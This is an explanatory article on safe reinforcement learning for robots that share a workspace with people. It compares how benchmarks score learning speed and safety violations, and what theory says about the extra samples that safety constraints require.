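# Sample efficiency and safety in reinforcement learning benchmarks for human-robot tasks

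## What does a robot trade when it learns under safety constraints?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Safe reinforcement learning also requires some measure of harm to stay below a limit. This is important for robots that share a workspace with people, since an untrained robot makes many mistakes, some of which could injure someone. Researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of usually simulated tasks, to compare how much experience each method needs and how much harm it does during training. The suspected trade-off is that a robot that avoids danger may need more experience to learn its task.

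In a simple task of this kind, a robot arm with six joints is mounted on a work table, and a person walks up to the table and works with a wrench. The arm must move from a fixed starting posture to a random target posture without hitting the person. Thumm and Althoff (2022) built this task in simulation in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, taking the person's movements from a motion-capture recording. The situation is still a standard one, and *HARP-Bench* (2026), a suite of 37 simulated manipulation tasks, has a category for it called co-presence, in which the robot pursues its own goal while a human does unrelated work nearby.

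Five times a second, the arm's controller reads the arm's joint angles and speeds, the target, and the position of the person's head and wrists, then picks an intermediate posture to move towards. Each cycle of observing, acting and receiving a reward is an environment step. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, in this case a neural network whose weights change during training. The reward for each step is 0 if the arm has reached the target and −1 if it has not. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the arm reaches the target, collides with something, or uses up 100 steps. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

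A method is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer environment steps to reach a given level of performance. Thumm and Althoff allowed up to 600,000 steps per training run. At 200 milliseconds a step, that is about 33 hours of arm movement, although their simulator ran roughly five times faster than real time.

### Cost, and the limit on it

The reward in the table task has no term for the person. Thumm and Althoff reasoned that a collision penalty was not strictly necessary because a collision ends the episode anyway. However, an arm that strikes the person on step 10 finishes with a return of about −10, which is higher than the −100 for an arm that stands still until time runs out. Whether a learner exploits this depends on how its algorithm treats the last step of an episode. Thumm and Althoff also tried a large collision penalty, but it did not improve training for the arm without a safety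 system.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei gave two reasons in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for keeping safety out of the reward. First, nobody can work out beforehand which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns dangerous behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't limit unsafe behaviour during training, even when the final policy is safe. They proposed that the environment return a second number, the cost, alongside the reward. In their benchmark, Safety Gym, the cost is by default 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise.

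With a separate cost, the learning problem becomes a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

maximise E[Σₜ rₜ] over all policies, subject to E[Σₜ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, each sum runs over one episode, and E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. A human chooses the cost budget, d. If a policy has an expected cost of 0.3 and the budget is 0.1, the constraint violation is 0.2. Some versions, including the one in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), give later costs less weight. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision after 100 steps counts for about 0.37 of a collision at the start, which is hard to justify from the point of view of the person at the table.

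A limit on the average number of collisions is much weaker than a ban on them. Suppose each collision counts as 1 and the limit d is 0.1. A policy that hits the person in one episode out of ten satisfies the constraint exactly, yet over 6,000 episodes it hits the person 600 times. The constraint also ignores how the harm is spread. In a task where contact does not end the episode, pressing against someone for ten steps in one episode out of a hundred gives the same average of 0.1. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) adds that the average is also taken over starting states. A policy could therefore be reliably dangerous from one starting position and still satisfy the constraint if it is harmless from the others.

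Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a positive budget suits costs such as battery drain or wear but makes no sense for collisions with people. Most published work still uses one; they cite a budget of 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used benchmark suite. Setting d to zero rules out every unsafe step, because costs cannot be negative and the average cost is zero only if every step's cost is zero. In practice, they say, existing methods tend either to break a zero limit or to keep it while barely doing the task. Ray and colleagues list several compromises: a cap on the probability of a high total cost, a cap on the average over the worst outcomes, or a separate limit for every state.

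The right definition of a cost depends on how the workplace handles contact. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps its force and pressure below limits. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023), a benchmark suite for robots working with people, uses speed and separation monitoring for reaching tasks and power and force limiting for handovers, where the robot cannot do its job without contact with the person. Some contact is acceptable even in the table task. In about a tenth of episodes with random targets, the simulated person walked into an arm that had already stopped, and Thumm and Althoff classed these as safe collisions.

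### Safety during training and safety afterwards

A robot can do a great deal of damage during training and still end with a safe policy. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the goal of the field as satisfying constraints during both training and deployment. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, call the first safe exploration and the second safe execution. Many methods address only one of them. Wagner and colleagues leave safe exploration out of scope and assume that training happens in simulation or another setting where damage is contained. Wendl and colleagues require the policy to stay within the safety budget in every training episode, but accept poor performance while the robot learns.

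The safety of the finished policy and safety during training need different measurements. Researchers check the finished policy by running evaluation episodes after training and comparing the average cost with the budget. For the training period, they need a running total, such as the cumulative violation, which adds up every excess over the budget from the first episode to the last.

Safety during training is the harder of the two to achieve. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that a robot learning without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Safety from the first episode therefore requires knowledge from another source. Wendl and colleagues, for example, start from a cautious policy that they assume is already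 safe.

Collisions during training don't matter much for a robot that trains only in simulation. In the version of the table task with random targets, the arm without a safety system hit the person in about 20% of episodes, or roughly 1,200 collisions over a full training run of 6,000 episodes, but the person was an animated figure. For such a robot, the finished policy matters, as does the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how the policy behaves in simulation and on the physical robot. Ray and colleagues expected training to move to the real world because people would prove too hard to simulate well.

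On hardware, every one of those collisions would be real. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a physical arm to plug in a USB connector, running three three-hour sessions for each method. A standard method with no safety layer averaged 56 unsafe events, such as pressing too hard or entering a forbidden region above the motherboard, per session, or about one every three minutes. The object at risk was a circuit board, and even a small fraction of that rate would be unacceptable for an arm learning next to a person.

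Experience is also harder to gather on hardware. *WorldSample* (2026) describes physical trial and error as the fundamental bottleneck for reinforcement learning in real-world manipulation. At ten steps a second, three hours yields at most 108,000 environment steps, less than a fifth of what Thumm and Althoff allowed in simulation. This is why the choice between on-policy and off-policy learning matters so much on a physical robot. On-policy learning uses only experience gathered by the current policy and then discards it, whereas off-policy learning stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. Shithil and Liu used an off-policy learner that could store 200,000 steps and made four updates for every new step.

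### Does caution cost experience or save it?

Many researchers expect safety constraints to slow learning. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The fastest way to do a task is often violent, so the reward pushes the policy towards the safety limit. Constraints also keep the robot out of places it would otherwise explore. If the robot has to learn the limits from data, its early errors may rule out even more places.

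Experiments with an existing safety layer suggest that part of the slowdown in learning under safety constraints is avoidable. The layer damped any movement at right angles to the boundary of the safe region, including movement away from it, so a robot that had come close to the boundary had trouble getting away. Robots learned significantly faster once the layer let these outward movements through unchanged. The safety guarantee stayed the same, provided that the model of the robot and its constraints is accurate. Since the constraint had not changed, the extra delay must have come from the way the layer enforced it.

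Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, found something similar with penalties. In a small grid world, an agent had to cross an island without stepping into the water. After a few early penalties, it rated nearly every square as dangerous and shuffled between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. When they let the agent observe its distance to the nearest water, it explored more of the island and learned the best route. A real robot would rarely know that distance. In simulated robot tasks, the agent instead learned a comparable estimate from its own experience, and it then learned faster and failed less often during training. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that safety must slow learning. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that a learner which may exceed the safety limit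 slightly needs no more samples, in order of magnitude, than one with no limit.

Safety constraints may also help a robot learn by preventing accidents that waste experience. When a collision ends an episode, the robot loses the remaining steps, and if collisions are common, it seldom sees what lies beyond the obstacle. Thumm and Althoff tested a version of the table task in which the shortest path to the target ran through the person. The unprotected arm collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and never learned to reach the target. With a shield, a verified controller that overrides unsafe actions, the arm learned to go around the person. When the targets were random, though, the unprotected arm learned slightly faster, and both arms finished with a success rate of about 65%. Both experiments used the same robot and learning algorithm, so whether a shield helps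 learning seems to depend on where the danger lies relative to the goal.

In the USB experiment, reducing accidents was not enough by itself to improve the final policy, though this was a single task with only three runs per method. Shithil and Liu's safety layer cut unsafe events from 56 to 15 per session, and the final policy's success rate rose from 0.71 to 0.83. When they used an older type of risk predictor with the same recovery behaviour, unsafe events fell to 35 but success did not improve (0.68). False alarms may explain the difference. Under unfamiliar conditions, the older predictor wrongly flagged about 35% of safe trajectories, against 9% for the new one, and each false alarm stops the robot from doing something harmless that it could have learned from.

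The same safety measure may slow learning by blocking harmless actions and speed it up by preventing accidents. Separating these effects requires running the same learning algorithm on the same task with and without the safety measure, and plotting success against environment steps. It also helps to vary the consequences of an accident. If protection speeds up learning because accidents waste experience, most of the benefit should disappear when collisions no longer end the episode. If caution itself slows learning, a stricter limit on safety violations should delay success even in a task where accidents use up no steps.

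Both learners would also need the same prior data, because a safe fallback policy or a set of human demonstrations contains information about the task as well as the danger. The comparison has to cover several training seeds, the random numbers that fix each run's initial network and exploration, because the same method produces different policies with different seeds. Thumm, Trost and Althoff trained each of their agents on five seeds.

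## How do benchmarks score learning speed and safety?

When Safety Gym came out in 2019, researchers in safe reinforcement learning had no agreed way to compare methods. Some looked at plots of safety cost during training and preferred curves with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted how often the robot entered a forbidden state. Ray and colleagues proposed a fixed protocol along with the Safety Gym tasks, and later suites have kept parts of it. The same training runs can produce opposite rankings depending on which score is used.

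### Safety Gym's protocol

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot moves around a cluttered arena to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost budget is 25, so the robot may spend an average of 25 steps per episode doing something unsafe. The two simpler robots train for 10 million steps and a four-legged one for 100 million. Ray and colleagues record three numbers for each run:

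- the final return, which is the average return per episode at the end of training
- the final cost, which is the average cost per episode at the end of training
- the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of environment steps

If the average episode of a run exactly meets the budget, the cost rate is 25/1,000, or 0.025.

The cost rate includes every cost, even those within the budget. Ray and colleagues called this choice "potentially controversial" but argued that equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. Dividing by the number of steps allows runs of different lengths to be compared, although a bad start can be hidden in the average of a very long run. Ray and colleagues also conceded that a run whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

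The ranking rule puts every method that ends over budget below every method that ends within it. Among those within budget, one method beats another if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. Many pairs stay unranked because methods with higher returns often have higher cost rates too.

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so Ray and colleagues divide each result by that of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that ignores cost. Suppose PPO ends with a return of 20 and a cost of 75, and a safer method ends with a return of 10 and a cost of 30. The safer method's normalised return is 10/20 = 0.5. Its normalised violation is its excess over the cost budget of 25 divided by PPO's excess, or (30 − 25)/(75 − 25) = 0.1. On a more dangerous task, where PPO's cost is 225, the same excess of 5 gives a normalised violation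 of only 0.025.

None of these numbers measures sample efficiency directly. Every method gets the same number of training steps, so a method that learns faster has a higher final return than the other methods only if they have not caught up by the end.

### What later suites changed

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) still compared returns with PPO's but divided the final cost by the budget. A policy counts as safe if it scores at most 1. With a budget of 25, a final cost of 30 scores 1.2 on every task, however dangerous the task is. The paper also plotted how much of training each method spent in bands such as "Strongly Unsafe" and "Strongly Safe", which shows swings that a cost rate averages out.

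To compare software implementations, Ji and colleagues summarised results on ten tasks as the average normalised return divided by the average normalised cost. This ratio is a poor summary of safety. A cost of zero on one task offsets twice the permitted cost on another, because the two normalised costs average to 1, which is the limit. A method that halves both its return and its cost also keeps the same score, even if halving the cost brought it within the limit.

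Researchers use a similar pass mark for offline learning, in which a policy learns only from recorded data. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows the protocol of DSRL, a benchmark of such recordings, and calls a policy safe if its average normalised cost in evaluation episodes is at most 1. However, it sets the budget for Safety-Gymnasium tasks at 10 instead of 25. A policy with an average cost of 20 would pass under the larger budget and fail under the smaller one, so readers need the value of d to interpret "safe".

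### How safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

Suppose the budget d is 25, one episode has a cost of 0, and the next has a cost of 50. The signed violations, cost − d, sum to −25 + 25 = 0, because a signed sum lets extra caution in one episode offset harm in another. The positive parts, max(cost − d, 0), sum to 0 + 25 = 25.

When violations are added up across episodes, overly safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) called this effect "error cancellations". Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, pointed out that an algorithm can be unsafe in every second episode and still have a total violation of zero. They note that if a vehicle crashes into a wall, driving overly safely in the next episode doesn't help. Such alternation happens in practice because many methods add a penalty for cost to the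 reward and raise it whenever the cost exceeds the budget. The penalty often overshoots, which makes the policy too cautious, and then falls until the policy is unsafe again.

Exceeding the budget can also make a method look like a fast learner. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) tracks regret, the total shortfall in return compared with the best safe policy. Two older methods had less regret than the new one at first because they were over budget, and only an unsafe policy can achieve a higher return than the best safe one. By the final episode, their regret had reached 94 and 88, compared with 57 for the new method.

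Taking the positive part, which replaces negative values with zero, stops safe episodes from cancelling unsafe ones only if it is done before the violations are added up. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) applies it to each episode's policy separately, so later safe episodes cannot offset earlier unsafe ones. The experiments in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) add up the signed differences over the whole run and only then replace a negative total with zero, so safe and unsafe episodes still cancel. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) is the strictest of the three because it sets a limit at every step, which prevents cancellation even within an episode.

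The budget limits only the expected cost, so single runs may exceed it, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If a policy's episodes cost 0 or 40 with equal probability, its expected cost is 20, which is within a budget of 25. Each episode's excess over the budget, counted as zero for episodes under it, still averages 7.5. That average may matter more to a person standing next to the robot, but it is not a constraint violation in the standard sense. Expected cost has to be estimated from a finite number of episodes, so the estimate for a policy close to the limit may fall above or below it by chance.

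### Formulas for speed and overshoot

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, introduced a suite of simulated robot tasks that runs on graphics processors, and added two scores for what happens during training. Their reason was that two algorithms can end with the same reward and cost after very different training runs. The score for learning speed is reward efficiency:

RewEff = [1 / (R* × (T₁ − T₀))] × ∫ R(t) dt

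R(t) is the average return per episode after t steps, and the integral runs from the start of training, T₀, to the end, T₁. R* is the highest final return that any compared method reached on the task, with final return averaged over the last tenth of the curve. The formula therefore gives the average height of the learning curve as a fraction of the best final return. A method that reaches a good policy early has a larger area under its curve than one that catches up only at the end.

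The score for safety during training is a normalised form of cumulative violation:

CumViol = [1 / (d × (T₁ − T₀))] × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

C(t) is the average cost per episode after t steps. The metric is 0 if C(t) never rose above the budget, and 0.5 if the average overshoot during training was half the budget. It takes the positive part before integrating, so periods under budget cannot cancel periods over it. But because C(t) is an average over episodes, low-cost episodes still offset high-cost ones.

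### Two invented learning curves

Comparing two made-up methods, A and B, shows how much the result depends on the score used. Each method trains for a million steps in episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost budget of 25. To keep the arithmetic simple, return and cost stay constant within each block of 200,000 steps.

| Steps (thousands) | 0–200 | 200–400 | 400–600 | 600–800 | 800–1,000 | Average |
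|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of A | 50 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 100 | 81 |
| Return of B | 10 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| Cost of A | 65 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| Cost of B | 20 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 25 |

A and B score the same on all three Safety Gym metrics, with a final return of 100, a final cost of 20 and a cost rate of 0.025. Their signed violations also both sum to zero, because the signed sum depends only on the average cost when episodes are of equal length.

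By CRAX's scores, A learns faster, while B stays much closer to the budget. The best final return is 100, so reward efficiency is 0.81 for A and 0.64 for B. A exceeds the budget by 40 in the first block and 15 in the second, an average of 11 over the five blocks, so its cumulative violation is 11/25 = 0.44. B exceeds it by 5 in two blocks, an average of 2, so its cumulative violation is 2/25 = 0.08.

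It is less clear that B is safer. If each unit of cost is one unsafe step, both methods took exactly 25,000 unsafe steps. Someone who wants as little harm as possible should be indifferent between them, as Ray and colleagues would argue. B is preferable if every policy during training needs to respect the limit.

Steps-to-threshold, the number of steps before a method's return first reaches a chosen level, measures sample efficiency most directly. The choice of level can change which method ranks as more efficient. Suppose method A reaches a return of 80 after 200,000 steps and 95 after 800,000, while method B first reaches both levels at 600,000 steps. B is then more efficient only at the higher threshold.

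Step counts also depend on the simulator. Tomilin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot on closely matched versions of one task in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, using the same type of algorithm. Returns levelled off near 3,000 in both, but reaching that level took about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The simulators compute contacts differently, and the implementations of the algorithm differ in their details. If a method needs half as many steps as a published rival tested in a different suite, the software may therefore explain the difference.

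Other researchers count how often a method is over budget. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports both the share of training episodes that exceed the limit and the size of the excess in those episodes. If every episode in a block has that block's cost, A and B are both over budget 40% of the time, but the average excess is 27.5 for A and 5 for B. *CSPO* (2026) measures the frequency only after the first 30% of training. A is over budget for 100,000 of the remaining 700,000 steps (14%) and B for 400,000 (57%). B looks four times worse because the score leaves out most of A's unsafe period. Leaving out the start may be reasonable for judging whether an algorithm's behavior has stabilized, but the start is likely to be the most dangerous part for a robot that learns near people.

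### Weaknesses of the two formulas

Reward efficiency depends on which methods are in the comparison. Suppose that on a second task A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.60. A then leads over both tasks, with an average of 0.655 to B's 0.62. If a third method reaches a final return of 200 on the first task, R* doubles there and the scores of A and B on that task fall to 0.405 and 0.32. B then leads, with an average of about 0.46 to A's 0.45, although neither method has changed.

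Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that the score is relative, and they leave PPO out of R* because its unsafe returns would push the other scores towards zero. The formula sets only the best final return to 1, and a method that climbs steadily from zero to that return scores 0.5, so their statement that the best method on each task ends up near 1 by construction isn't quite right.

The formula also counts reward in full when the robot is over budget. In CRAX, the method with the highest average efficiency also exceeded the budget most. The score doesn't work for tasks with negative returns either. In Thumm and Althoff's table task, every step short of the target earns −1. If the best final return were −40, an arm that averaged −50 over training would score 1.25 and a slower one that averaged −80 would score 2, so the slower arm would appear more efficient. A researcher could avoid this by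 using the success rate instead of the return.

Cumulative violation has a similar problem with its denominator, the budget. The score is undefined when the budget is zero, which is the natural choice for harmful collisions with people, and a very small budget turns even a slight excess into a large score. Both scores also depend on the length of the run. If A and B continued for another million steps at their final level, A's cumulative violation would halve to 0.22, even though A would have caused no less harm.

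A policy can have a perfect cumulative violation of zero and still take many unsafe steps. For example, a policy with a cost of 24 in every episode never exceeds the budget. Another policy, with a cost of 0 for nine tenths of training and 75 for the rest, has a cumulative violation of 0.2 but an average cost of only 7.5. The first policy scores better on cumulative violation, but the second scores better on cost rate and takes less than a third as many unsafe steps.

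### Plots and counts of wins

A reward-cost plot shows reward and cost without combining them into one score. Each point is a method, or one setting of a method, with return on one axis and a measure of cost on the other. A point is on the Pareto frontier if no other point is at least as good on both axes and better on one. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, plotted final return against the sum of positive violations during training. They obtained many points for each method by varying how quickly its penalty adapts, and averaged each point over four runs. Plotting many points is fairer than plotting one per method, which might compare one method at a cautious setting with another at a risky one.

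The choice of axes can still change the conclusion. On a plot of final return against final cost, A and B are the same point. On the axes Stooke and colleagues chose, B dominates because it has the same final return and less violation. If reward efficiency replaces final return, neither dominates and both are on the frontier.

Benchmarks often reduce such results to a count of the tasks each method wins while staying safe. In CRAX, a method wins a task if it has the highest final reward among the methods whose final cost is below 25. A tiny difference in cost can decide a win. On the easiest version of a navigation task, a constrained method called FOCOPS earned the highest reward, 37.2, but its cost was 25.1. PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO with an adjustable cost penalty, won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. In a shorter set of runs with the same settings, FOCOPS earned 36.8 at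 a cost of 24.8 and would have won.

The count of wins is also a poor measure of how reliably a method keeps to the limit. In CRAX, plain PPO won 2 of the 24 tasks because its policies on those tasks happened to stay within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian also won 2, although it was safe on 96% of the tasks and PPO on only 12%.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) applies a related idea to all of training. It counts the episodes in which the robot reaches its goal and, separately, those in which it does so without breaking a constraint. The safe goal count combines learning speed and safety in one easily interpreted number, but it doesn't record how the other episodes failed. For example, a robot that reaches the goal safely in 900 of 1,000 episodes and hits someone in the other 100 gets a higher count than one that reaches it safely in 800 and runs out of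 time in the other 200.

### From steps to robot time

Environment steps vary in duration, so sample efficiency measured in steps does not show how many hours a robot would need to learn. At the table arm's pace of 200 milliseconds per action, a million actions take about 56 hours. Tomilin and colleagues train for 500 million steps. That would take about 46 days of continuous movement for their simplest robot, which acts every 8 milliseconds, and about 116 days for their two-jointed arm, which acts every 20 milliseconds. In simulation, PPO completes the two-jointed arm's run in 13 minutes on a single graphics processor.

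Methods can rank differently by training time than by number of steps. A method that needs 100,000 actions of 200 milliseconds uses fewer steps than one that needs 500,000 actions of 20 milliseconds, but on a physical robot the first would take 5.6 hours and the second 2.8. The number of steps also depends on what counts as a step. In the Human-Robot Gym suite, Thumm and colleagues run an inner control loop several times, for example 25, for each action the learner chooses. With 25 cycles per action, counting cycles instead of actions would make the step count of the same run 25 times higher.

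These conversions cover only the time in motion. A physical robot also needs time to return to its starting position, and someone has to repair what it breaks. Experiments with real people have therefore used far fewer steps. In *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions* (2019), a robot learned a shared task with one person in 3,500 interaction steps and 45 minutes. It made up for its limited experience by reusing stored data, updating its networks 140,000 times, or 40 times per step.

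Unsafe steps also convert to time. A run of 10 million steps that exactly meets Safety Gym's budget contains 250,000 unsafe steps. At 200 milliseconds per step, the robot would act unsafely for about 14 hours, and its cumulative violation would be zero.

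## How many more samples does theory say safety costs?

Theorists study how many episodes any method would need, not just the existing methods that benchmarks compare. A safety constraint adds almost nothing to that number if the finished policy may violate the constraint slightly. If the policy must meet the constraint in full, the number can rise a hundredfold or more.

### Two standards for the finished policy

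A learner should output a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best achievable under the cost budget d. Relaxed feasibility allows the policy's expected cost to be as high as d + ε, while strict feasibility limits it to d. Both standards require success only with high probability, because any method can fail on an unlucky sample.

The difficulty of the strict standard depends on the Slater constant, ζ, which is how far the safest policy stays below the safety budget. If the budget is 3 unsafe steps per episode and the safest policy averages 1, then ζ is 2.

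Liu, Li and Yang, in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that their algorithm needs about this many episodes:

- SAH³/ε² for relaxed feasibility
- SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and H the number of steps in an episode. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, so an episode's return and cost are each at most H. The formulas omit constant factors and logarithms. The first formula has a fairly simple interpretation. The chances of moving from one state to another may differ at every step, so there are SAH distributions to learn, and estimating a quantity that ranges up to H with an error of ε takes on the order of H²/ε² samples.

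The strict bound is larger by a factor of (H/ζ)². With H = 20 and ζ = 2, strict feasibility needs about 100 times as many episodes. If the relaxed version took three hours of robot time, the strict version would take 300 hours.

### Where the factor comes from

A learner can only estimate a policy's cost, because its model of the environment is itself an estimate. A policy with an estimated cost of exactly d may have a higher true cost. To be strictly safe, the learner must use a lower budget, d − Δ, where the margin Δ covers the estimation error.

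Aiming lower sacrifices some return. To see how much, imagine a robot that follows the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes, chosen at random, and the best safe policy in the rest. Its expected cost is at most

(1 − Δ/ζ) × d + (Δ/ζ) × (d − ζ) = d − Δ

so it meets the tighter budget. It loses at most H in each episode that it gives to the safest policy, or HΔ/ζ on average. The best policy under the tighter budget does at least as well as this mixture, so tightening the budget by Δ costs at most HΔ/ζ in return.

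Liu, Li and Yang allow half of the error ε for this loss, which gives a margin of Δ = εζ/(2H). For H = 20, ζ = 2 and ε = 1, the margin is 0.05, so the learner has to estimate costs to within 0.05. Under relaxed feasibility, an error of about 0.5 is acceptable. The strict learner therefore needs about ten times the precision, which takes about 100 times as many samples because the number of samples grows with the square of the precision.

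| Slack of the safest policy (ζ) | Margin (Δ) | Strict episodes relative to relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 40,000 |

Costs cannot be negative, so ζ is never larger than the budget. Safety Gym's budget of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps therefore implies a factor of at least (1,000/25)² = 1,600. With a budget of zero, ζ is also zero and the strict bound is infinite. This makes sense because trial and error alone can never show that a robot's collision rate is exactly zero. After n episodes without a collision, the rate could still be about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so a ban on collisions has to rest on other knowledge, such as how quickly the arm can brake.

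The relaxed bound can also require many more episodes when the budget is small. An error of 1 in a return of up to 20 may be acceptable, but an extra collision per episode is not. If the budget is 0.1 collisions and the excess has to stay below 0.01, setting ε to 0.01 instead of 1 multiplies the number of episodes by 10,000. An ordinary learner with the same ε would need just as many, but it wouldn't ordinarily need such a precise return.

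### Could a better algorithm avoid the cost?

Under relaxed feasibility, the worst-case sample bound can be improved only by constant and logarithmic factors. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a special case of the constrained problem, in which the limit never restricts the policy, so its lower bound of SAH³/ε² episodes also applies to the constrained problem.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, proved the lower bound for strict feasibility in a different setting. They studied tasks with no fixed end and a discount factor of γ per step, and assumed a generative model, which is a simulator that can start from any state and try any action. Every strictly safe method then needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) simulator queries in the worst case. Their proof uses a family of environments that differ in a single transition probability,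 and the learner has to detect that difference.

A small example shows why the learner can't avoid this. Suppose a fast route has a safety cost of either 3.00 or 3.05 per episode, a cautious policy has a cost of 1, and the budget is 3. If the fast route's true cost is 3.05, the robot has to use the cautious policy in at least 2.4% of episodes to keep its average within the budget. A robot that can't tell which cost is right has to do this in either case, so if the true cost is 3.00, it gives up the fast route's higher return in those episodes unnecessarily.

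A method that learns by acting could also run in a simulator, so the lower bound for simulators also applies to it. Liu, Li and Yang convert the bound to episodes by replacing 1/(1 − γ) with H. However, one bound counts simulator queries and the other counts whole episodes, so I trust the match in ε and ζ more than the match in the power of H.

The same dependence on slack appears in tasks that run continuously. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, measure return and cost as long-run averages per step, and their bounds for strict and relaxed feasibility differ by a factor of 1/ζ². Here ζ is the slack per step, which corresponds to ζ/H in an episodic task, so a slack of 0.1 again gives a factor of 100. They also prove lower bounds, but one covers only methods that sample every state-action pair equally often.

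Adding safety constraints does not by itself require many more samples. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning with Safety Constraints* that the number of samples needed for relaxed feasibility grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. In their formula, with 1,000 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and a 5% chance of failure, 100 constraints need about 20% more samples than one. Their bound grew with the square of the number of states, which Vaswani and colleagues later reduced to linear growth. Under strict feasibility, extra constraints can indirectly increase the number of samples by more, because a single policy has to leave slack under all of them and ζ may shrink.

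Another practical problem is that the strict algorithm takes ζ as an input. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) notes that ζ is hard to estimate in practice, but that any positive lower bound works, though it requires more samples. Guessing half the true value halves the margin and roughly quadruples the number of episodes.

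### Safety in every training episode

Strict feasibility applies only to the policy the learner returns. During training, Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm underestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions so that it will try them, and it may exceed the budget as a result. The returned policy is a mixture that picks one of the training policies at random for each episode. Its average cost is within the budget, but some of the policies in the mixture may exceed it.

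Because safety from the first episode requires prior knowledge, theorists usually assume that the learner starts with a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the budget by some margin m. For example, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) make this assumption in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that starts with a policy known to stay within the cost budget. The algorithm overestimates the cost of anything it has seldom tried, and runs a new policy only if this pessimistic estimate is within the budget. At first it repeats the known policy. If that policy costs 2.5 and the budget is 3, it continues until its pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost falls below 2.75, halfway between the two. It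 then picks the most promising policy among those whose pessimistic estimates are within the budget.

With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs has an expected cost within the budget. Over a large number of episodes K, the algorithm's regret grows in proportion to √K/m, where m is the margin, so the average shortfall in return per episode halves each time K quadruples. For margins below 1, the bound on the initial waiting period grows in proportion to 1/m², so it is 100 times as long for a margin of 0.1 as for a margin of 1.

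Without a known safe policy, the learner loses the guarantee of safety in each episode. Liu, Zhou and colleagues give a second algorithm for this case, which requires only the knowledge that some policy has a particular cost below the budget. It exceeds the budget in early episodes, but its total violation stays below a constant however long training continues, if episodes under budget are allowed to offset those over it. The constant can be enormous because it depends on a number of early episodes that grows with H⁴S³A/m², where m is the gap between the budget and that policy's cost. For a toy problem with 10 states (S), 2 actions (A), 20 steps (H) and a gap of 2, this expression is 80 million, before including constant factors and logarithms.

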